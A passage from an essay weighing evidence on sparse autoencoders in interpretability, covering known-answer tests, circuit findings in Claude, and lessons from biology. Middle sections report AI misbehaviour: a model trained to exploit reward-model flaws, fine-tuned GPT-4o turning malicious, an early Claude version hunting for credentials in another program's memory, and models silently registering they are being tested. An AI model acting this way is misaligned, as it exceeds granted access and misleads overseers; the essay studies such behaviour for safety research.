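The return of the lost latents is more impressive, because the theory gave a reason to expect it and the earlier data on splitting did not. Peng and colleagues found it by starting from a hypothesis about how networks represent things. They didn't have to guess which concepts the models contained, so this is a success for the modest thesis. But they used the domain theory to decide which SAEs to train, how many latents the SAEs could use at once, and what to look for.

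### Common features and rare ones

The recovery principle helps reconcile the favourable and unfavourable results. The SAEs in the artificial tests recovered the most frequent directions and missed the rest, and on GPT-2, stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. The principle predicts both patterns. A latent that is common and recurs across seeds and sizes therefore probably reflects something real in the activations, and an intervention can then show whether the model uses it. There is less reason to trust a latent seen in only one SAE, even if its name is convincing.

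Two results from the critics still count against the atomic theory, or at least against relying on it. First, the theorem applies only to SAEs that come close to the best possible dictionary, and three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed to find the right dictionary even when every direction was equally common. Second, Lim and colleagues found that the latents closest to their neighbours were the most likely to recur. Peng and colleagues expect mixtures to point in similar directions, because they share atoms, and expect separate atoms to overlap less. If the latents that recur are mixtures, then SAEs can agree on mixtures as readily as on atoms. Lim and colleagues used small SAEs and different models, so nobody can yet say whether larger SAEs would split these latents into atoms.

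Rare features are a problem on either view. Someone checking a model for a dangerous behaviour may be looking for a feature that is active in one text out of a million, and SAEs trained on ordinary text are least likely to recover such rare features. The theory suggests training the SAE on texts where the feature is common, but researchers would have to suspect what they were looking for in order to choose those texts.

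## When the right answer is already known, does bottom-up analysis find it?

A plausible account of how a language model works can go unchallenged for a long time because nobody knows the right answer. One remedy is to test the method on something people already understand. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial data, and three of the four SAE designs they tested missed nearly all of the true directions. But those data were only sums of directions, with no computation to explain. Other researchers have used systems that perform computations, including a computer chip, networks that predict moves in board games, and a language model with a planted secret. Failures in these tests are easier to interpret than successes, because a method that fails on a simple system deserves little trust on a complicated one, but success may not carry over.

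### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard tools of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation that reproduces the state of each one. Jonas and Kording could therefore record and alter any part of the simulated chip, which nobody can do with a human brain. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each.

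Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends the contents of two one-byte registers through an arithmetic unit and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

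Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,565 transistors that made no difference, 1,560 that stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. Each of those 186 does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not. A neuroscientist could correctly find that disabling one of them stops only Donkey Kong, but would be wrong to call it a Donkey Kong transistor, because it isn't specialised for that game.

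Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting brightness, and they suspect that the responses reflect differences between stages of the game. Researchers who name a latent after the texts that activate it can likewise mistake a correlation for the latent's function.

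Several other tools returned results that looked like brain data:

- Pairs of transistors showed little correlation, yet the joint activity of 64 transistors looked nothing like that of independent parts.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether one region's past helps to predict another's future correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
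- An algorithm that looked for patterns in the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one.

Of the methods in the study, non-negative matrix factorisation was the most similar to an SAE. It approximates the table X of every transistor's activity over time as closely as possible by the product WH of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The activity at each moment is then a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because they found by hand that six gave the most interpretable results, and they compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

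So the algorithm found real variables without being given them. But knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes, and Jonas and Kording recognised the clock only because they had the list of signals. The test is also harder for this method than it would be for SAEs, because six patterns cannot separate the jobs of 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording mention other limits, such as the method's inability to represent a hierarchy. They add that better theories would have helped, because researchers who knew that chips contain adders could have searched for them.

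### The broken radio

The chip study was inspired by a satirical essay, Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik, who studied cell death, complained that his field seemed to understand its subject less as it gathered more facts. To test biologists' approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined them trying to repair a transistor radio.

They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one by one. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal rod and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object matters. Anyone who knows that radios receive different wavebands will guess that both objects are aerials, which settles the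 argument.

The biologists eventually catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. They can then replace a visibly burnt part, but they cannot repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because they cannot tell the settings from how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik blames the biologists' language. They draw arrows between the proteins that interest them, while engineers use standard diagrams that include quantities and in which they can recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers.

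The essay provides no evidence for its diagnosis, because no biologist really tried and failed to repair this radio. The chip study also complicates the diagnosis. According to Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer who has traced the components and drawn the circuit diagram has understood the radio. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip and could simulate it perfectly, but their analyses did not explain how it works. An engineer also has domain theory, such as knowing what an adder looks like and what it is for.

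### Was the chip a fair test?

When the study first circulated in 2016, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He argued that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain the software is the hardware. Brains also have backup circuits and change as they learn. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is smaller, deterministic and made of one kind of part. A language model resembles a brain in that what it has learned is in its connections, but researchers can record and alter all of it, as they can with the chip.

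The study's choice of behaviours is a weaker point. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that the recordings cover ten seconds with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording concede that starting up three games uses only some of what the chip can do. They also think disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Better experiments with the same tools might therefore have found more.

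Krakauer and colleagues doubt that a recording of a whole game and better algorithms would have been enough to understand the chip. The data contain endless patterns, and without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do, nobody would know which ones to pursue. They recommend starting as an engineer copying the machine would, by studying how the score, the figures on the screen and the joystick relate to one another, and then asking how the chip makes the game work that way.

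Krakauer and colleagues give the way animals locate sounds as one example. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could compare a sound's arrival times at the two ears by delaying the signals by different amounts and detecting which ones coincide. Biologists later found such a circuit in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings alone would have led them to it. Gerbils, however, solve the same problem with a different algorithm. A good theory of the task helped biologists know what to look for, but they could not infer from it which algorithm a particular animal uses.

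This is an argument for starting with a specific hypothesis, which is a stronger requirement than having domain theory. The chip study cannot settle it, because Jonas and Kording did not run a hypothesis-led analysis of the chip for comparison. Their results show that several popular tools are insufficient by themselves, but not whether the same tools would work for someone who knows about adders and has no hypothesis about this chip.

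### Reading a game board from a network

Board games allow a more direct test of SAEs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies one network trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Although the networks received only lists of moves, the chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work with probes had shown that both networks represent the positions of the pieces.

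Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each network and compared the latents with every combination of piece and square, 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. They used two scores, both of which run from 0 to 1. For coverage, they took the single latent that best detects each fact, such as a knight on f3, and marked it down for firing when the fact was false and for staying silent when it was true. For reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find all the latents that were right about some fact at least 95% of the time, then tried to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games from those latents together. The best results were:

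| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a randomised network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs captured most of the board but spread it across many latents. Suppose that ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each latent is always right when it fires but misses 90% of the knights, so its coverage score (the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.1) is only about 0.18, even though the ten together detect every knight. A researcher who examined only one of them would probably give it too narrow a name, or none.

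Knowing the answer made the test better at detecting differences. In Heap and colleagues' work, description scores were about the same for a large trained network and a randomised one, but in this test the randomised networks did far worse. The usual measures also rated SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents as equally good, but the larger ones did better on the board scores.

Probes beat SAEs on every measure, but they are trained on labelled boards. The Othello study *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) nevertheless favours SAEs, arguing that probes mainly detect features useful for classification, while SAEs are better at separating the parts of compositional features. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs without labels but needed labelled games afterwards to learn what each latent meant. They also had to define those labels in the right terms. The latents tended to track "my" pieces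 and "my opponent's" pieces rather than white and black, so labels based on colour could have made good latents look bad. They avoided this problem by using only positions in which White was about to move.

A list of pieces and squares does not explain how the network gets from the position to a legal move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) asked whether a network's activations reveal illegal Othello moves without labelled examples. They measured the distance between activations from one move to the next, compared this with 2,000 legal games, and looked for moves at which the distance became shorter than it had been just before. Given one illegal move and one legal one, their score ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they measured the distance in an SAE's latents instead, the best of eight designs reached about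 75%.

That gain is modest, and it depended on knowing the right answers, because Cao and colleagues identified the best design by how well it did on moves already known to be illegal. Their detector also started from a specific hypothesis, that a broken rule would affect the length of the steps. Unlike their supervised probes, it cannot identify which rule a player broke.

### A model with a planted objective

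People who already know the answer may find it when they would otherwise have missed it, so a stricter test withholds the answer from them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret aim. The model first learned about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit some of these flaws, and went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

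Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them worked it out. Those three used methods including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the aim.

This is closer to real discovery than the board games are, because the teams did not know what kind of problem to look for. But it is weak evidence for SAEs in particular, because the successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data contained descriptions of the flaws. Measuring what SAEs add would require one team with the internals but not the data, and another with the data but not the internals. A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself, since this model was trained on plain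 descriptions of the behaviour.

### Proteins, butterflies and DNA

Biologists can also check latents against databases built on decades of experiments. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and compared the latents with known properties such as binding sites. They found up to 2,548 matching latents in a layer, covering up to 143 known concepts. At most 46 of a layer's neurons matched, covering 15 concepts. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues similarly found latents in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, for the boundaries between exons, which cells keep in a gene's message, and introns, which they cut out.

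In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with older methods on an image model. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on one set of photographs and tested it on another, in which people had labelled the objects. By a lenient standard, 26% of the types of object had a latent that detected them. The figure was 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for clustering the activations. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains small and large dictionaries together, raised it to about 40%, still less than half, but its reconstruction error was more than three times as high.

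All these tests are easier than discovery, because researchers start with a known concept and pick the latent that fits it best. Someone looking for an unknown concept has to notice the right latent among thousands. Beattie and colleagues tried to narrow the search using photographs of look-alike subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies. They supplied only the names of the subspecies and ranked the latents by how well each one separated two subspecies. They compared each latent's activity on every photograph of one subspecies with its activity on every photograph of the other. A latent that is more active on the first subspecies in 90% of these pairs scores 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, and one that is more active on the first in half the pairs scores 0.

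Experts already use certain markings to identify the subspecies, and latents for those markings consistently ranked high. Nobody had to guess which markings matter, as the modest thesis requires. Biologists still had to decide which butterflies to compare, and they needed to know the markings to recognise them in the results. If the two subspecies had been photographed against different backgrounds, a latent for the background would have ranked high too. Beattie and colleagues describe their results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

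Some findings are only partly new. Simon and Zou used their latents to fill in annotations missing from protein databases. These were new instances of known concepts, so biologists already knew how to check them. A latent that matches nothing in any database is much harder to judge. It may reflect unknown biology, a mixture of familiar features or a quirk of the SAE, and biologists may need a new experiment to find out which.

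Researchers seldom run such experiments. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. In 86% of them, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half judged the explanations by visual inspection, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successes and did not disclose whether other attempts had failed.

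Zhou and colleagues tested five methods that score how much each position in a DNA sequence contributes to a model's prediction. The models predicted where certain proteins bind to DNA, and experiments had already located the true binding sites. For a protein called CTCF, which has a long and distinctive site, every method usually pointed to roughly the right place. For two others, SP1 and TBP, the methods almost always missed the site, although a researcher could still have found a few good examples to publish. None of the methods was an SAE, so the results do not measure how well SAEs work, but SAE research can also rest on a few striking examples.

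The methods may have described the models correctly despite these failures. SP1 binds in stretches of DNA rich in the letters G and C, and a model could predict binding fairly well by detecting those stretches without using the binding site itself. An explanation that pointed to the site would then match the biology but be wrong about the model.

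## What have learned features revealed that researchers had not guessed?

Testing a method on systems with known answers can expose its mistakes, but showing that it can make discoveries takes a finding that researchers did not expect and an experiment that confirms it. Two of the best-documented examples come from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes and adds numbers.

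### Planning a rhyme

The team gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models write one token at a time, so the researchers expected the model to write most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the attribution graph showed that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Latents for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them, and they in turn made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

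To test this, the researchers changed the latents at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added "green" at each token in turn, which affected the last word only at the line break. The planned word affected the middle of the line too. The "rabbit" latents had promoted latents for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Without the "rabbit" latents, the model chose a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

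On the four-grade scale, this is a mechanism with a step missing. The plan is stored at the line break but affects later words, so the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, must carry it forward. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so the graph cannot show why the model attends to the line break when it produces those words.

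The researchers supplied the question and the two candidate answers, improvisation and planning. Earlier research had also found signs of planning in language models. But the team expected improvisation, and the latents showed planning instead. Someone who already suspected planning could have trained a probe to detect the rhyming word at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, but argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it.

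It is less clear how often the method can do this. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the words. They call their published examples a biased sample, from the quarter or so of prompts where they found the graphs satisfying. They did not write down their expectations beforehand, so their report that many findings surprised them relies on memory.

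### Adding 36 and 59

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One used latents for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and estimated the sum at about 92. The other computed only the last digit. A latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a latent for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes gave the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

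The team could say precisely what these latents did because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each latent was active. They chose that test because they knew how addition works. Researchers studying individual neurons had already described models adding with a collection of rough heuristics, so the general strategy was not a complete surprise.

The team was surprised to find that much of the ordinary text that activated the latent for 6 plus 9 contained no sums. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the end time of an observation that began at minute 6 and would last 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, the publication year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted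 year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was doing this addition.

This is the most impressive result in the study, because nobody designed the citation as an arithmetic problem, yet the same part explains the model's behaviour in both settings. The mechanism is somewhat general, but it is far from a theory of how language models calculate. The researchers do not know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, and not all the interventions fit their explanation. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but it gave 91.

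### Why bad advice makes a model malicious

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice can also cause it. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

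In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause by comparing latents before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and took as candidates the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most.

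The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate latent, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. They kept the ten latents that produced the most malicious answers while leaving the text coherent, and looked at what activated them. The strongest, latent 10, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Several others activated on sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

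They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice about cars, so making that character more active helps the model reproduce the fine-tuning data, but that character also gives bad advice about everything else.

Steering the original model is weak support for this, because the researchers had picked these latents for their ability to make it misbehave. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models gave better evidence, since it made them less malicious and worked across models trained on different subjects. Latent 10 also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, its activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Malicious answers appeared only at much larger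 shares, about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Evidence from outside the SAE also supports this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and versions of it that were rewarded for bad advice sometimes described themselves there as playing another character, such as a "bad boy". A careful reader of those transcripts might therefore have thought of the explanation without an SAE.

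Wang and colleagues showed that the latents affect the models' answers, and they sketched a plausible mechanism. They did not trace how fine-tuning strengthens the latents or how the latents change the answers, which they say may require work on circuits. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviours of any fine-tuned model.

The researchers did not have to guess that a toxic character was involved, but several of their choices helped them find it. They trained the SAE on the kind of text GPT-4o first learned from, because they suspected that the relevant representations formed then. They also knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts, the toxic persona and three of the sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But without a known behaviour, they would have had nothing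 to measure when they steered the model.

The researchers ranked latents by how much their activity rose and set aside those at the bottom of the list, so they found latents that drive the misaligned behaviour but missed ones that protect against it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the bottom of the list and found several latents related to answering questions and giving advice. Many of these could make a misaligned model behave better but had little power to make a normal model behave worse.

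### A latent with the opposite effect

By 2026, laboratories were using these tools on models they were preparing to release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports its tests of the model, includes a finding that researchers could not have predicted from the latents' names. Someone asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A latent Anthropic had named "unsafe and risky code" was active during the attempt and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

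Strengthening this latent sharply reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. One might have expected strengthening it to make the model more reckless, since the toxic persona latent drove the behaviour in GPT-4o. Weakening this latent also reduced the search, because the model then never considered looking in memory and did the task by ordinary means.

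Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both a risky action and the fact that it is bad. Weak steering would then introduce the idea of the action, while strong steering would trigger a refusal. In some other situations, moderate steering made bad behaviour more common before stronger steering suppressed it, which fits this explanation. The experiments show that strengthening the latent causes these changes in behaviour, but the explanation of the mechanism is still a hypothesis. The results also show that an accurate name for a latent may not be enough to predict what strengthening it will do.

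This discovery began with human expectations. To monitor the model during training, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents that matched them. The researchers added others they noticed while reading transcripts. They then chose which latents to steer partly based on their names.

In the same investigation, the researchers tried to find out why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during the later stages of training. They struggled to trace the changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands found examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

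Anthropic has also looked for thoughts that a model does not express. In the audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, and found cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not say so. In a set of tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic classed 7.6% of turns as showing such awareness, and a version of the tool found signs of it, usually unspoken, in most of those turns. These descriptions can include invented details, and a probe for the same concept agreed with them only weakly. Researchers were also already looking for this concept. A harder test is to investigate a model that somebody has deliberately made to misbehave. On a benchmark of this kind, AI agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data, which the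 successful human teams in the earlier hidden-objective audit had been able to read.

### Learning about the world from text

Researchers can also use an SAE to study the subject matter of a text instead of the model that reads it. Movva and colleagues introduced one such method, HypotheSAEs, in 2025, and Peng and colleagues present it as a leading success for SAEs. Suppose a researcher has thousands of news headlines and knows how many readers clicked on each. The researcher runs the headlines through an embedding model, trains an SAE on the embeddings and keeps the latents that best predict clicks. A language model then names these latents, and each name becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

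The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older techniques based on topics and short phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Skipping the SAE and selecting numbers directly from the embeddings gave worse results.

Researchers do not have to guess which concepts matter, but they do have to choose which outcome to study. In another paper, Movva and colleagues chose people's preferences between language models' answers, the kind of data that companies use to train these models. They found that people tended to prefer toxic answers and to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. Anyone training a model on these data would want to know this but might not have thought to check.

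These findings list concepts that correlate with an outcome, but a concept can predict clicks without causing them. If stories about protests get more clicks and also tend to have surprising headlines, surprise will predict clicks even if readers care only about the protests. To find out whether surprise matters, an editor would have to show readers the same story under more and less surprising headlines.

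### When the concept is known in advance

SAEs have done much worse when researchers knew what they were looking for. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 tasks in which a classifier answered a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a tweet was happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The classifier that used latents did no better, even when they made the tasks harder by providing few examples, mislabelling some of them or making one answer much rarer than the other.

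The second evaluation, AxBench, covered 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each concept and compared ways of telling them apart. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including training a standard classifier on the activations and asking a language model. Wu and colleagues also tested steering. For example, they might ask a model where to go today and try to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the bridge. Fine-tuning the model and telling it to mention the concept both worked better than strengthening the SAE latent that best detected the concept.

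The choice of latent may explain part of the steering result. A latent that responds to text about a bridge may not be the one that makes a model talk about the bridge, and Arad and colleagues later found that SAEs steer well when researchers select latents more carefully. The detection result is harder to dismiss, because an SAE's copy of an activation loses some information and cannot add any. A classifier that reads the original activation should therefore have the advantage, given enough labelled examples.

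In 2025, after these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues on the team explained their wider shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models to problems where they could measure whether their work helped. Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, and now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

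These decisions do not prove that taking models apart cannot work. One reason Lindsey gives is urgency, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and their misbehaviour needs investigating now. But the group that produced the rhyme and addition results no longer treats complete decomposition as its main goal.

### Does the distinction between known and unknown hold?

Peng and colleagues reconcile these failures with the successes through their distinction between known and unknown concepts. Many tools can detect a concept a researcher names, or add it to a model's output, but cannot suggest which concepts to look for. An SAE supplies a list of concepts that is short enough to search but still broad enough to include some the researcher did not expect.

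They also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm when the aim is to find ideas. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it may still lead a researcher to suspect that surprise matters. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the latent.

The argument is convincing for ideas that researchers get from the SAE. It does not help with concepts that the SAE misses because they are rare or absorbed into other features, since researchers then have nothing to test.

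The evidence for the distinction is also weaker than the evidence against using SAEs as detectors. Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing the results, and they rest their case mainly on HypotheSAEs and the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Movva is co-lead author of their paper and lead author of HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs did at least beat several rival methods at the same task. No second team tried a different tool on the rhyming couplet, so the Claude study shows that transcoders can lead to a discovery but not that they do so better than other tools.

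Individual neurons are now an obvious rival to SAE latents, because they also come as a ready-made list and need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, much as OpenAI had compared latents, and included a case of emergent misalignment. The neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the fine-tuned models, and steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. If that holds for the largest models, the advantage that Peng and colleagues describe comes from having any searchable list of meaningful parts, whether or not an SAE produced it.

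In the best cases, too, researchers specified part of the answer and found another part in the latents. OpenAI's researchers knew the behaviour but not its cause, while Anthropic's began with a list of familiar worries and discovered that one of the matching latents worked in an unexpected way. The modest thesis requires only that researchers need not guess the parts in advance, and the rhyme, the journal citation and the toxic persona all meet that condition. But in each case researchers chose a behaviour to explain before they looked at the latents, and they relied on experiments to decide which latents mattered.

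## Where did hypothesis-free biology go wrong?

Biologists were searching very large datasets for patterns about two decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and some of their most publicised findings did not hold up. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner dismissed this kind of work as "low input, high throughput, no output" science. Critics have explained in detail what went wrong with a blood test for ovarian cancer, lists of genes that predict survival from breast cancer, and a map of the functional parts of the human genome. The cause in each case might have been the lack of a hypothesis or the lack of controls, which are comparisons that show what the results would look like if the claim were false. Researchers who start with a specific hypothesis can also neglect controls.

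### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when about 35% of patients survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of those diagnosed at the earliest stage. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) looked for an early sign of the disease in blood. They put each sample on a coated chip and used a laser to knock proteins off it and down a tube. Lighter proteins fly faster, so the flight time gives a protein's mass relative to its charge. The result for each woman was a spectrum, a list of signal strengths at about 15,200 mass-to-charge values.

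With no proteins specified in advance, a search algorithm began with hundreds of random sets of 5 to 20 values and kept those that best separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without. It then recombined them until a set of five values separated the two groups completely. When the researchers applied this pattern to 116 new samples, it identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 controls as cancer-free. The researchers did not know which proteins produced the pattern, but suggested that it could be used for diagnosis anyway. They also expected the search to discard noise, because noise would not help separate the groups.

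Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed these data and two more datasets that the same group had put online. The second dataset came from running the same blood samples on a different type of chip, and the third came from running 253 new samples on that type of chip.

In the first dataset, the algorithm had put 16 women with benign diseases in their own category, which looked like a success. But their spectra closely resembled those in the second dataset, so someone had probably changed the chip or the equipment partway through the experiment. The pattern the group reported for the second dataset also failed to separate cancers from controls in the third. Most suspiciously, two values were enough to separate the third dataset perfectly, and one of them was 2.79, which is far too low to come from a protein. The instrument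 should record only noise at that end of the spectrum, and that noise should be the same for women with and without cancer.

It can come to depend on it if the two groups go through the machine at different times. Suppose a laboratory runs its samples on Monday and Tuesday, and the instrument drifts overnight. The signal at one value is then

y = μ + αc + βd

where μ is the normal signal, c is 1 for a cancer sample and 0 for a control, and d is 1 on Tuesday and 0 on Monday. The effect of cancer is α and the effect of the drift is β, which biologists call a batch effect. If the laboratory runs every control on Monday and every cancer on Tuesday, c and d are always equal. The two groups then differ by α + β on average, and no analysis of these data can tell how much of that is cancer. If half of each group runs on each day, the drift raises both averages by β/2 and the difference between them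 is α. Laboratories therefore randomise the order of their samples.

Testing a pattern on new samples does not reveal a batch effect if those samples went through the machine in the same way, because the drift affects them too. So the result on 116 new samples could not rule one out. Baggerly and colleagues could not tell whether a batch effect had produced the original five-value pattern, because the group that found it had posted only processed versions of those spectra, and the pattern did not work on them.

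The original group replied that it had mixed cancers and controls at random on each chip, and that the signals at very low values might come from real but poorly understood small molecules. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007), Baggerly, Coombes and Morris pointed out that the group's website now described the samples in the third dataset as not randomised. In a later study, the group had run all the controls before all the cancers and defended this as part of the design.

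The group also cited another team, which had chosen 18 values using the second dataset and found that they perfectly separated cancer patients from healthy women in the third. Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 values chosen at random did almost as well. For 13 of the team's 18 values, the signal was stronger in cancer patients in one dataset but in healthy women in the other, which is hard to explain if the signal came from a protein produced by the cancer.

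The missing safeguards were a randomised running order and a test on separately processed samples. A specific hypothesis would not have replaced either. A team that measured a single protein, chosen for good theoretical reasons, could have made the same mistake if it had run all its cancer samples on one day and its control samples on another. The review *Proteomic Workflows for Biomarker Identification Using Mass Spectrometry* attributes false results in this field to problems such as poor patient selection, poor sample storage and running samples in sequence.

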